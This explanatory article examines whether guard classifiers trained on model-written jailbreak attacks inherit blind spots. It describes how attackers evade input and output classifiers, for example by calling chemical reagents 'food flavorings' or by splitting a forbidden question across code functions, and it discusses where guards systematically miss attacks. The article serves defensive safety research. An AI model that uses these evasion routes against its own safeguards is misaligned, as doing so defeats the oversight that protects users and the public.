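# Blind spots that guard classifiers inherit from the models that write their training attacks

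## How a guard classifier is trained on attacks written by a model

A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that screens the inputs and outputs of an AI system, called the protected model, and can block whatever it labels as harmful. Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around that training with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. Examples include very long prompts and oddly placed capital letters, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of one well-documented guard from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

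A guard learns to tell attacks from ordinary use by training on examples of both, usually a great many. For many guards, a language model called the generator writes these examples, and it often comes from the same family as the model being protected. This method is fast and inexpensive, but it may leave the guard with an inherited blind spot. This is a type of attack that the guard misses because the generator rarely or never wrote one like it, or because the model that labelled the training data misjudged it.

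The guards discussed most in this debate have a narrow purpose. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's summary, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and bring out detailed answers. They reason that a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs many correct answers in a row and cannot check any of them. In their toy calculation, such a person has a 95% chance of completing each step with an unguarded model. With a guard, the person gets a full answer 60% of the time, with the same 95% chance of success, and a half-detailed answer 40% of the time, with a 50% chance. This lowers the average chance per step to 77%, and over fifty steps it cuts the chance of finishing by a factor that they put at about 100,000. That number is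 only an illustration, because the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 have the same target. Anthropic does not intend them to block commonly available single facts, such as the formula of sarin, though they often do.

### Inputs, outputs and exchanges

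A guard can be an input classifier, which reads the prompt before the protected model answers it. It can also be an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model produces it and stops the output once its estimate of harm passes a threshold.

The output classifier has a large advantage here because it doesn't need to recognise the attack. A plain recipe for a nerve agent looks the same whatever trick the user played to get it. Sharma and colleagues credit output screening with making several well-known universal jailbreaks less effective, including prompts that contain a long run of faked examples of compliance.

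Attackers respond by disguising the answer or the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a protected model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output classifier received a text about flavourings. Others split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, so that each fragment looked harmless to the input classifier. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with its prompt. In human tests, it cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half.

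Cunningham and colleagues gave their ordinary input classifier the whole exchange, without any special training. So at least part of the output classifier's weakness came from seeing the answer without its prompt. More or better training attacks would not have helped it interpret an answer that makes no sense on its own. Researchers need to rule out this kind of cause before attributing a missed attack to the generator.

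### The training pipeline

Sharma and colleagues published the fullest description of how such a guard is made, although they withhold some details for security. Anthropic's summary illustrates the rules with mustard, which is allowed, and mustard gas, which is not. A harmless example makes the process easiest to follow, so the example here is a cook who asks why home-made mustard turns out milder with hot water than with cold.

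People begin by writing a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted half covers everyday chemistry, including the chemistry of cooking, but also some harmful content, such as instructions for making a fake ID, that this guard is not meant to flag. Adding training data based on the permitted half raised robustness by over 40%, probably because the guard could then distinguish forbidden from permitted content more precisely and did not need a lax threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users.

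**Queries and answers.** Next, a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, writes queries across all the categories, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. This is the first step that relies on a model's judgement, and it does so for a large number of examples. The rule mentions only the chemistry of cooking, so the model chooses the specific topic, mustard and hot water, and how a person would phrase the question. It does the same for the forbidden categories. Each example's label apparently comes from its category too. The mustard question gets an answer about an enzyme that heat disables, and the pair moves to the next step labelled as harmless.

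Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or wander off the subject, and Sharma and colleagues found that such examples degrade the guard. They therefore prompt a second model to find refusals and remove them. For example, if the generator had refused a request because it contained the word "mustard", the filter would remove that pair. Filtering has a side effect that they do not discuss. If the generator often refuses a certain kind of request, the training data will end up with fewer examples of that kind unless someone adds more.

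**Augmentation.** The surviving examples then go through transformations meant to change their form but keep their meaning. These include translation, paraphrase by a language model, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), known jailbreak techniques, and combinations of these. The mustard question might be translated into French, reworded, and placed inside a role-play about a medieval kitchen. It would still be labeled harmless, which teaches the guard that role-play alone isn't harmful. However, the guard also learns to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the content, so a request to answer the same question in cipher would be labeled harmful. People choose the transformations and models carry out some of them, so a bad translation or a paraphrase that loses the original meaning can get into the training set.

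Automated red teaming uses a model to attack a system and find its failures. A helpful-only model receives forbidden queries from the earlier steps and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and writes new attacks. It outlines a conversation in stages before filling in each one, which allows for long attacks over many turns. The attacks run against a target system, and helpful-only models judge whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also checks whether the answer covers enough of what an unrestricted model would have said to the original question. The researchers added this last check after attacks that had drifted away from their question made the guard worse.

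Models make nearly every decision in this step. Successful attacks join a pool from which the generator draws examples for its next attempts, so a technique that works early can lead to more attacks of the same kind. This step starts from forbidden queries, so it doesn't use the mustard question. But to keep the balance, a model also writes a roughly equal number of similar innocent questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

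**Benign pools.** Finally, the training set takes in large collections of ordinary queries. For these Anthropic paid outside contractors and used no production data.

When Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming, its attacks and the matching innocent questions made up less than 2% of the training samples. They left it out of their later chemical-weapons guards because the innocent questions lay too close to the forbidden categories. Much of the variety in attack *forms* must therefore have come from the transformations, which people compiled from techniques they already knew. A guard from this pipeline depends on the generator mainly for topics, wording and how a dangerous request sounds. So in the best-documented case, the guard is trained on more than the attacks a model can invent.

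A guard can also inherit blind spots from the model it is built from. Sharma and colleagues built the prototype guard from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it protected, and the later version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got the best results when they started from a Haiku model that had only been pretrained. Starting from the version with harmlessness training worked less well, and they suspect this was because that model already had a broader notion of harm that conflicted with the constitution.

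A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still trained on synthetic data made in the same way. They also trained a probe, a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations and needs very little compute. For the probe, they replaced the pipeline's yes-or-no labels with graded scores from another guard, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Performance was about the same with either kind of label, which is mildly reassuring about the labels, although both kinds derive from the same generated data.

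### Why developers use synthetic attacks

For a long time, the alternative was to have people write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), crowdworkers wrote them by hand, which the researchers call expensive and possibly slow at scale. The researchers knew of successful attack types that their dataset lacked, and they saw no attacks on the model's ability to write code. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a model to produce half a million test questions from a one-line prompt, compared with 2,598 in its human-written comparison set.

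Real attacks are also scarce, which is another reason to have a model write them. *Fence* (2026), a project on small guard models, lists the lack of adversarial examples as one of the major challenges and adds that human annotation is often infeasible at the scale needed. The problem must be worse for chemical or biological weapons, since serious requests are presumably rare and few experts would want to write thousands of them. A guard also needs more than attacks. The requirements listed in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), whose developers used 74 different generators, include harmless examples that look risky and coverage of many languages, which no log of real traffic provides ready-made.

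Privacy also restricts how freely developers can train on the conversations they have from actual use. Anthropic states that its monitoring of harmful interactions is subject to limits on retention and privacy.

The most practical reason to train a guard on model-written attacks is probably that developers can update it quickly. If the rules change, they edit the constitution and run the pipeline again. Sharma and colleagues did this to switch from a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to one on chemical weapons alone, and they patched weaknesses during development without collecting data by hand. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic has a model write large numbers of similar attacks and retrains the guard on them, aiming to fix the weakness within days to weeks. This works better against close copies of the reported attack than against unfamiliar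 ones.

Synthetic data does not necessarily resemble real attacks closely. *Fence* warns that it is hard to make generated data match real data in meaning and distribution. Cunningham and colleagues list both automated red teaming and data closer to production traffic as ways to improve guards.

### The argument in four claims

The case for inherited blind spots usually comes as one thought, but it contains four claims:

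1. The generator covers attack types unevenly, with plenty of examples of some and few or none of others.
2. The gaps lie where the generator itself is weak, so the missing attacks are the ones that would work on it.
3. The guard inherits the gaps and fails to flag those attacks.
4. Attackers find the gaps and get useful help through them.

Uneven coverage is the most plausible of these. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, so synthetic data tends to leave out rare ones. The survey is about human perspectives and social bias, not jailbreaks, but Perez and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that a biased attack-writing model favours some kinds of input and so limits the diversity of red-teaming tests. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples in the hope that the rare kinds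 would appear too.

All this can be true even if the other claims are false. A generator might write thousands of role-play attacks and hardly any that hide a request in computer code, perhaps only because role-play is more common in its training text. We still wouldn't know whether the generator would itself fall for the code trick. Perez and colleagues expected something close to the opposite of the second claim. They used the same model as attacker and target, and predicted a large overlap between the problems the target has and those the attacker can find. In their example, the attacker asked for a particular entity's e-mail address, which the target had memorised. They offer only this example for the prediction, and the target was a 2022 chatbot, but it shows that familiarity with a weakness might help a generator write attacks on it.

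A gap in the training set need not become a gap in the guard. The guard is a fine-tuned language model, so it may recognise a trick from pretraining that was missing from its training attacks. An output classifier may also catch the harmful answer without recognising the trick. Wrong labels are harder to overcome, because a guard that has learned to classify an attack as harmless will keep doing so however many examples it gets.

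Even a real blind spot may be of little use to an attacker, because many disguises also degrade the protected model's answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Some attackers do get through, as one team did with a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demo of February 2025. Their success proves that there was a blind spot, but not how it arose. Tracing it to the generator would require knowing how often that type of attack occurred in the training data, how the labelling model classified it, and whether the attack also fools the generator.

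## Why samples from one model cover attacks unevenly

Suppose a developer asks a generator for 100,000 attacks. On each attempt, the generator has some probability of writing an attack of type k, which we can call q_k. A set of N independently written attacks then contains, on average,

N × q_k

examples of that type. If half of what the generator writes is role-play, the guard gets about 50,000 role-play attacks to learn from. A type that the generator writes once in a million attempts has an expected count of only 0.1. The chance that it appears in the set at all is 1 − (1 − q_k)^N, which is about 9.5%. To get a hundred examples of it, the developer would need about a hundred million attacks. These numbers are only an illustration, and real pipelines don't draw attacks independently, because developers spread their prompts over many categories and may feed successful attacks back in. So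 q_k is best read as an average over all the prompts in a pipeline, and it changes when the prompts change.

The cost of such a gap depends on what attackers do. Let p_k be the share of real attacks that belong to type k, and m_k the fraction of those that the guard misses. The guard's overall miss rate is the sum over all types:

p_1 × m_1 + p_2 × m_2 + p_3 × m_3 + …

Suppose a guard misses 60% of one attack type and 2% of everything else. If that type makes up 5% of attacks, the overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.9%, which seems low. If attackers then notice the weakness and use that type more, until it makes up half their attempts, the miss rate rises to 31% even though the guard hasn't changed. An attacker who uses only that type gets through 60% of the time.

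An average score therefore hides the gap until attackers adapt. The gap is even harder to see when a developer tests the guard on fresh attacks from the same generator, because the weak type's share of that test is q_k instead of p_k. If q_k is one in a million, the measured miss rate will be 2%.

### How narrow model output is

Language models often repeat the same few answers when many others would fit the prompt. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The paper also mentions a dataset of GPT-4 stories, 59% of which begin with "Once upon a time".

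The best-known measurement of this sameness used ordinary requests rather than attacks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each. The queries were based on what real users had asked chatbots. They compared pairs of answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar content. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, which suggests that adding a second generator may not fill many of the first one's gaps.

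Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same query share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. In responses shared by the original researchers, they found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests. There is also no human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

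Schaeffer and colleagues' most useful result for guards is that models gave a few common answers and many rare ones. Jiang and colleagues had described the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" as two clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, the weaver in 13.6%, and there were 35 other comparisons, most of them very rare. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the river's share was 90%, but there were 144 different comparisons in total. Much of this variety came from models that answered with a list of metaphors instead of one.

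The models produced one output far more often than any other, and many outputs only rarely. If attack types follow the same pattern, the generator can write many of the types missing from a training set but seldom does.

### Typicality bias

Some of this concentration probably comes from the stage after pretraining, when people rate or compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text even when it is no better.

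To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then asked whether raters found a response more helpful when a base model, which has had only pretraining, gave it a higher probability. They wrote the reward that training aims for as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

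*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α, the weight raters give to typicality, at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be zero.

The effect on the trained model follows from the usual training objective, which maximises reward but charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers that are equally useful, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power

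γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is greater than 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose that γ is 2 and each attack type is a single text. If the base model writes one type a thousand times less often than its most common type, that ratio grows to a million. In a set of 100,000 attacks made up almost entirely of the most common type, the expected number of examples of the rarer type falls from about 100 to 0.1.

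It's uncertain how far this carries over to attacks. HelpSteer contains ratings of ordinary assistant answers, and the main experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* use creative writing, simulated dialogue, factual questions and mathematics problems. A helpful-only generator has presumably learned from similar human ratings, so it should have some of the same bias. But attack types also differ in how useful they are, and the formula then no longer reduces to a simple power. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for several answers with a probability for each, which relies on the trained model having kept its variety.

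### Rare types and types that the generator never writes

Raising a positive probability to a power can make it tiny but never zero. Typicality bias alone therefore makes some attack types rare, and a developer can still find them by sampling more. Three million attacks would give a 95% chance of at least one example of the one-in-a-million type. But if q_k is exactly zero, the expected number of examples, N × q_k, is zero however large N gets.

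A generator may never produce a given type of attack for several reasons. The attack may be newer than the generator's training data, or the instructions in the prompt may rule it out. The sampling method can also remove it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and many sampling methods discard every token whose probability is below some cutoff to keep out nonsense.

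Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined what those cutoffs remove. At chosen points in a text, they tried possible next tokens, let the model finish each version, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. Across 14 models, they found acceptable tokens scattered far down the ranking among unacceptable ones. A cutoff strict enough to keep out nonsense therefore also removes many good continuations. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, doesn't solve the problem because much of the probability it moves goes to unacceptable tokens.

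These losses build up as a text gets longer. If a cutoff removed a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good texts would still be reachable. The researchers measured the effect over at most three steps and extended it to longer texts with a theorem that assumes the losses recur. An attack type disappears only when the generator can no longer reach any text that uses it, but a cutoff can do that to a type that was already rare.

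The effect of extra sampling is easiest to see on questions whose answers are all known. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on such questions and found that it covered 48% of the known answers when it generated up to 10, 92.8% with up to 100, and only 94.1% with up to 1,000. With a different prompt, coverage was 76% at 100 answers and 91% at 1,000, so the point where extra sampling stops adding much depends on the prompt as well as the model. The results don't show whether the model would produce the missing answers extremely rarely or never.

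Guard developers can't draw this curve because nobody has the full list of attack types. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of jailbreaks as open-ended and difficult to enumerate in advance. If the generator stops producing new types, developers can't tell from its output whether it has covered nearly all of them or has only reached the limit of what it can produce.

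### Why paraphrases add few ideas

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 original attacks and a second model paraphrases or translates each one 99 times. The developer now has 100,000 texts, but the generator has chosen an attack type only 1,000 times, and a faithful paraphrase or translation won't add a type that is missing from the originals. The one-in-a-million type therefore has a 0.1% chance of being in the set, compared with 9.5% if the generator had written all 100,000 attacks itself.

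Paraphrasing is still useful because it keeps the guard's verdict from depending on one wording. Other transformations, such as putting a request into a cipher or a language the guard handles badly, can create a separate type of attack, but the idea for it comes from the people who chose the transformation.

The usual measures of diversity can fail to distinguish varied wording from varied ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings use rose from 44 to 120 across the pooled answers. The effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that change was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers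 did fall, from 48% to about 35%. However, the labelling model could not classify about 40% of the answers to the strongest prompts, twice the share for the plain one, so the count of ideas is also uncertain. High embedding diversity in a set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the set contains many attack types.

### Measurements on attacks

There is much less evidence on attacks themselves. Tava (2026) ran one small experiment, described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, that used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model to attack a smaller model from Microsoft. Tava rewarded the attacking model for each success but not for variety, and trained the defending model to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava then had the attacking model write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests.

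By the end of training, the attacks on a given request had lost 37% to 39% of their spread in the embedding space. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, depending on the run. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss of spread was 28% to 32%.

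The mix of attack types changed as well. The table gives each type's share of the successful attacks in Tava's three runs combined.

| Attack type | Before training (20 successes) | Early in training (541) | Late in training (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical case | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Change of format, such as a list or code | 65% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 30% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
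| Innocent-looking backstory | 0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Role-play | 0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Disguised wording | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the first column are weak evidence, because a type with a true share of 14% would be absent from a sample of 20 about one time in twenty. The 5,616 successes in the last column are more informative. A guard trained on them would get thousands of examples of fictional framing and at most two of claimed authority. The runs differed only in their random seeds, but they also produced different mixes of attack types. In one run, fiction and hypothetical cases made up 79% of the final successes, while in another, four types each made up between 17% and 32%.

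The table counts successes, so a type could be rare because the attacking model seldom wrote attacks of that type or because those attacks seldom worked. A program assigned the types by comparing embeddings, and no person checked them. Tava also ended the training early, partly for budget reasons.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each of two attacking models into 35 known strategies. The model trained alone had collapsed onto a single dominant tactic, while the one trained with a defending model kept a balanced mix. Tava's attacking model also trained with a defending model but narrowed anyway, so this kind of training doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, and neither measured q_k for a generator that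 simply follows prompts, like the one behind much of Anthropic's training data. The most common attacks from such a generator may be quite different.

A generator can write attacks that are hard to catch and still cover only a few types. *NodeSyn* (2026), a structured method for building synthetic test queries, produced queries that one guard wrongly passed as safe 56% of the time. The same guard passed only 14% of human-written queries.

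### Refusals and lists of known techniques

Filtering out refusals can remove a larger share of some attack types than of others. If a fraction s_k of the attacks of type k remains after filtering, the training set contains N × q_k × s_k of them. If a generator attempts two types equally often but refuses nine times out of ten on the first and never on the second, the guard gets ten times as many examples of the second.

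Helpful-only models refuse less, but not every developer starts with one. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners, one of whom recalled trying to use an "aligned" model for safety testing. Another stressed that synthetic data inevitably reflects the capabilities and limitations of the model that writes it. But refusals need not be a large problem. In Tava's experiment, where the prompt described an authorised safety evaluation, at most 2.9% of the attacks in any test after training began were invalid, counting both refusals and attacks of the wrong length.

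Quality filters can also narrow the data. The generator described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses real prompts and benchmark prompts as seeds, but the developers first remove role-play jailbreaks from this pool. They also tell the generator to reject harmful requests wrapped in fiction, history or the past tense, because such examples are often mislabeled. This helps keep the guard from learning from wrong labels, but it also lowers q_k for some of the best-known jailbreaks unless another part of the pipeline adds them back.

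Many developers also give the generator a list of known techniques to vary. The synthetic data for *JavelinGuard* (2025), for example, includes systematic variations of known exploits, along with edge cases written by people. A list works well for rare types that somebody already knows about. If the generator writes claims of authority once in ten thousand attempts, a developer can ask for 5,000 of them by name. But the list doesn't raise q_k for techniques that aren't on it, and their q_k may drop to zero if the prompts ask only for listed techniques.

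The lists may be narrow. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, most jailbreak methods still depend heavily on strategies that people designed, and often produce prompts that recycle fixed patterns. Yin and colleagues warn that broader coverage, which a longer list might provide, can make a guard more cautious, so that it also blocks more harmless requests.

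## Why a model underrepresents attacks on its own weaknesses

Gaps in a generator's attack coverage would matter less if they were random. Many of the attack types it neglects probably don't work on the protected model, so missing them does little harm. The case for inherited blind spots is much stronger if generators tend to neglect the attacks that do work. That requires some link between a model's weakness to an attack and its failure to produce good training examples of it.

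A model may underrepresent attacks on its own weaknesses because it does not recognise those attacks as harmful. For example, an attacker can split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program. If a model answers because it treats the program as ordinary code, it may never produce such a program when a developer asks it for attacks. It may also label one as harmless when another model writes it.

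Models sometimes comply with requests that they would classify as harmful if asked. For example, a long role-play might overcome a model's refusals without hiding what the user wants. This kind of weakness needn't affect the data that the model writes or labels. The distinction between failing to refuse and failing to recognise harm matters most for helpful-only generators, which comply with nearly any harmful request, so their "own weaknesses" can only mean attacks whose purpose they fail to recognise.

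### Three ways to lose an attack

The generator may be unable to come up with the attack at all. The clearest case is a string of apparently random characters that makes a model comply, which attackers can compute if they have access to the model's weights. A language model can't inspect its own weights as it writes, so the training data it produces will practically never include a string that works on itself.

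In other cases, the generator could write the attack but rarely does. The causes described so far, such as typicality bias, don't depend on whether the attack works on the generator. But the rarer attacks may still be the more effective ones, because developers train their models to refuse well-known jailbreaks. The attacks most common in public text are therefore probably the ones current models resist best. If so, a generator that mostly reproduces common attacks will write many that no longer work and few that do. Any generator trained on the same public text would have this problem, whether or not it belongs to the protected model's family.

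The model that labels or filters the data may also misjudge an attack that the generator does write. A refusal filter can lose examples too, but a wrong label does more damage because the example stays in the training set and trains the guard to give the wrong answer.

Developers can tell these failures apart once they know which attack is missing. If the generator writes good examples when the prompt describes the technique, it was already able to write them. If the raw output contains examples that are missing from the training set or labelled harmless in it, the labelling or filtering model caused the failure.

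### When the labelling model misjudges an attack

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 attacks of a type that is hard to recognise, and the labelling model recognises 300 of them. The other 700 are a problem whatever the developer does with them.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 attacks of one type stay in the training set mislabeled as harmless, and the other 300 are labeled harmful. The guard learns to pass the 700, and the effect on the 300 depends on whether it can distinguish the two groups. If it can't, it fits the labels best by assigning every attack of this type a 30% probability of being harmful, so it blocks none of them at a 50% threshold. If the 300 are the clumsier attacks, the guard learns to block clumsy attacks and pass subtle ones. Generating ten times as many attacks doesn't help, because 7,000 of the 10,000 would then be mislabeled.

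If the developer drops the 700 instead, the guard gets 300 correctly labelled examples. That is much better, and the guard may generalise from them to the rest. But the data no longer includes the hardest cases, which the guard most needed to train on.

The developer might not notice either problem. If the same labelling model also labels a test set of 1,000 new attacks, it will label only about 300 of them as attacks. A guard that reproduces those labels exactly would get a perfect score while letting the other 700 or so through.

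Labelling models vary widely in reliability. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers from language models. Three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, while a classifier trained for the task found 97.4%. A developer can avoid the least reliable models by checking a few hundred labels by hand. The problem may be greater for unfamiliar attacks. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges become less reliable when they assess jailbreaks or answers from different models, and earlier studies found that small changes in style can make them miss many more harmful answers.

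Anthropic's pipeline avoids part of this problem. Because its labels apparently come from the categories, no model has to recognize a forbidden question after a transformation has disguised it. Automated red teaming does rely on models as judges, but they assess the target's answer, which is often easier to judge than the attack. Sharma and colleagues also instructed their input classifier to flag any conversation that it can't understand at all. That rule helps with ciphers, but not with a disguise that reads like ordinary text.

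### One model family in every role

A model can get an attack wrong in up to four roles in a pipeline: generator, labelling model, guard and protected model. Suppose the model in each role fails on one attack type in ten. All four would fail together on one type in 10,000 if their failures were independent, and on one in ten if they all failed on the same types. Models from one family share much of their training data and sometimes their starting weights, so their failures should be closer to the second case.

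The best evidence on how closely models' errors match comes from ordinary exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

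Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A developer may therefore gain little from using a majority vote of several models to fix bad labels.

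Kim and colleagues also estimated that coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement on errors in the set with 349 models, and 2.2 points in the set with 71. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points in the larger set, the only one for which they had that information. In the smaller set, accuracy mattered more than the company. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, and the effect was larger when both models were accurate. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. So the problem seems to be worst within a family, but replacing one strong model with a competitor's may remove only a small part of it.

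Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

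Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would agree on 52% of the questions, with both right on 49% and both choosing the same wrong option on 3%. If they agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of their single answers.

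Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity (measured by CAPA). Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation for individual judges was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

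The same bias would be harmful in a labelling model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A labelling model that misreads a disguised request as the protected model does would likewise be unlikely to flag it.

Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers warn that oversight by other models could therefore become less independent as models improve. Their results are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and both studies used models that are now several generations old.

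In an experiment closer to training a guard, they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after correcting for the gap in accuracy. On questions that the labeller got wrong but that the larger model could answer after training on correct labels, the larger model was still right 71.9% of the time when trained on the labeller's labels. A guard might therefore use what it learned in pretraining to classify some of the 700 mislabelled attacks correctly. This would be harder if the guard were smaller than its labelling model, or if most labels for an entire attack type were wrong.

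None of these experiments measured similarity on attacks. Kim and colleagues' measure wouldn't work on a guard's verdicts, because two models that both misjudge an attack always give the same wrong answer, "harmless". CAPA would work, since it also reflects how often the two models are wrong on the same cases. A developer could calculate it for the labelling model and the protected model on human-labelled attacks. To test the claim about the generator, the developer would also need to compare how often the generator writes each type of attack with how often that type fools it. The most direct result on guards is reassuring. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a guard from the protected model's own family was about as hard to evade as guards from two other families.

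### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already seen a model's own attacks become poor training data in image recognition. A small change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. In adversarial training, developers add such altered images to the training data with the correct labels.

A cheap way to make them takes one step. For each pixel, the attacker computes whether making it brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

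altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the classifier's loss)

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a classifier can do well on images altered by one-step attacks in two ways. It can become robust, so that no small change fools it. Or its loss can become sharply curved around each training image, so that the direction computed in one step no longer reliably leads to changes that would fool it. The training objective rewards both equally because it only counts errors on the one-step attacks.

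They found the second outcome in Inception v3, a classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on its own one-step attacks. The attack was a close variant of the formula above, aimed at the category that the classifier ranked as least likely. Before that training, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a stronger attack with many steps could cause, and afterwards it reached 7%. Adding one small random step before the computed one raised the trained classifier's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Attacks computed on the trained classifier were also weaker against other classifiers. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the version of Inception v3 without that training.

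*Ensemble Adversarial Training* addressed the problem by adding attacks made on other classifiers that stayed fixed during training. The classifier being trained couldn't make those attacks weaker, so it had to learn to resist them. The table gives the percentage of images that each version of Inception v3 got wrong. The last column gives the highest error rate among attacks that Tramèr and colleagues computed on classifiers that had played no part in training.

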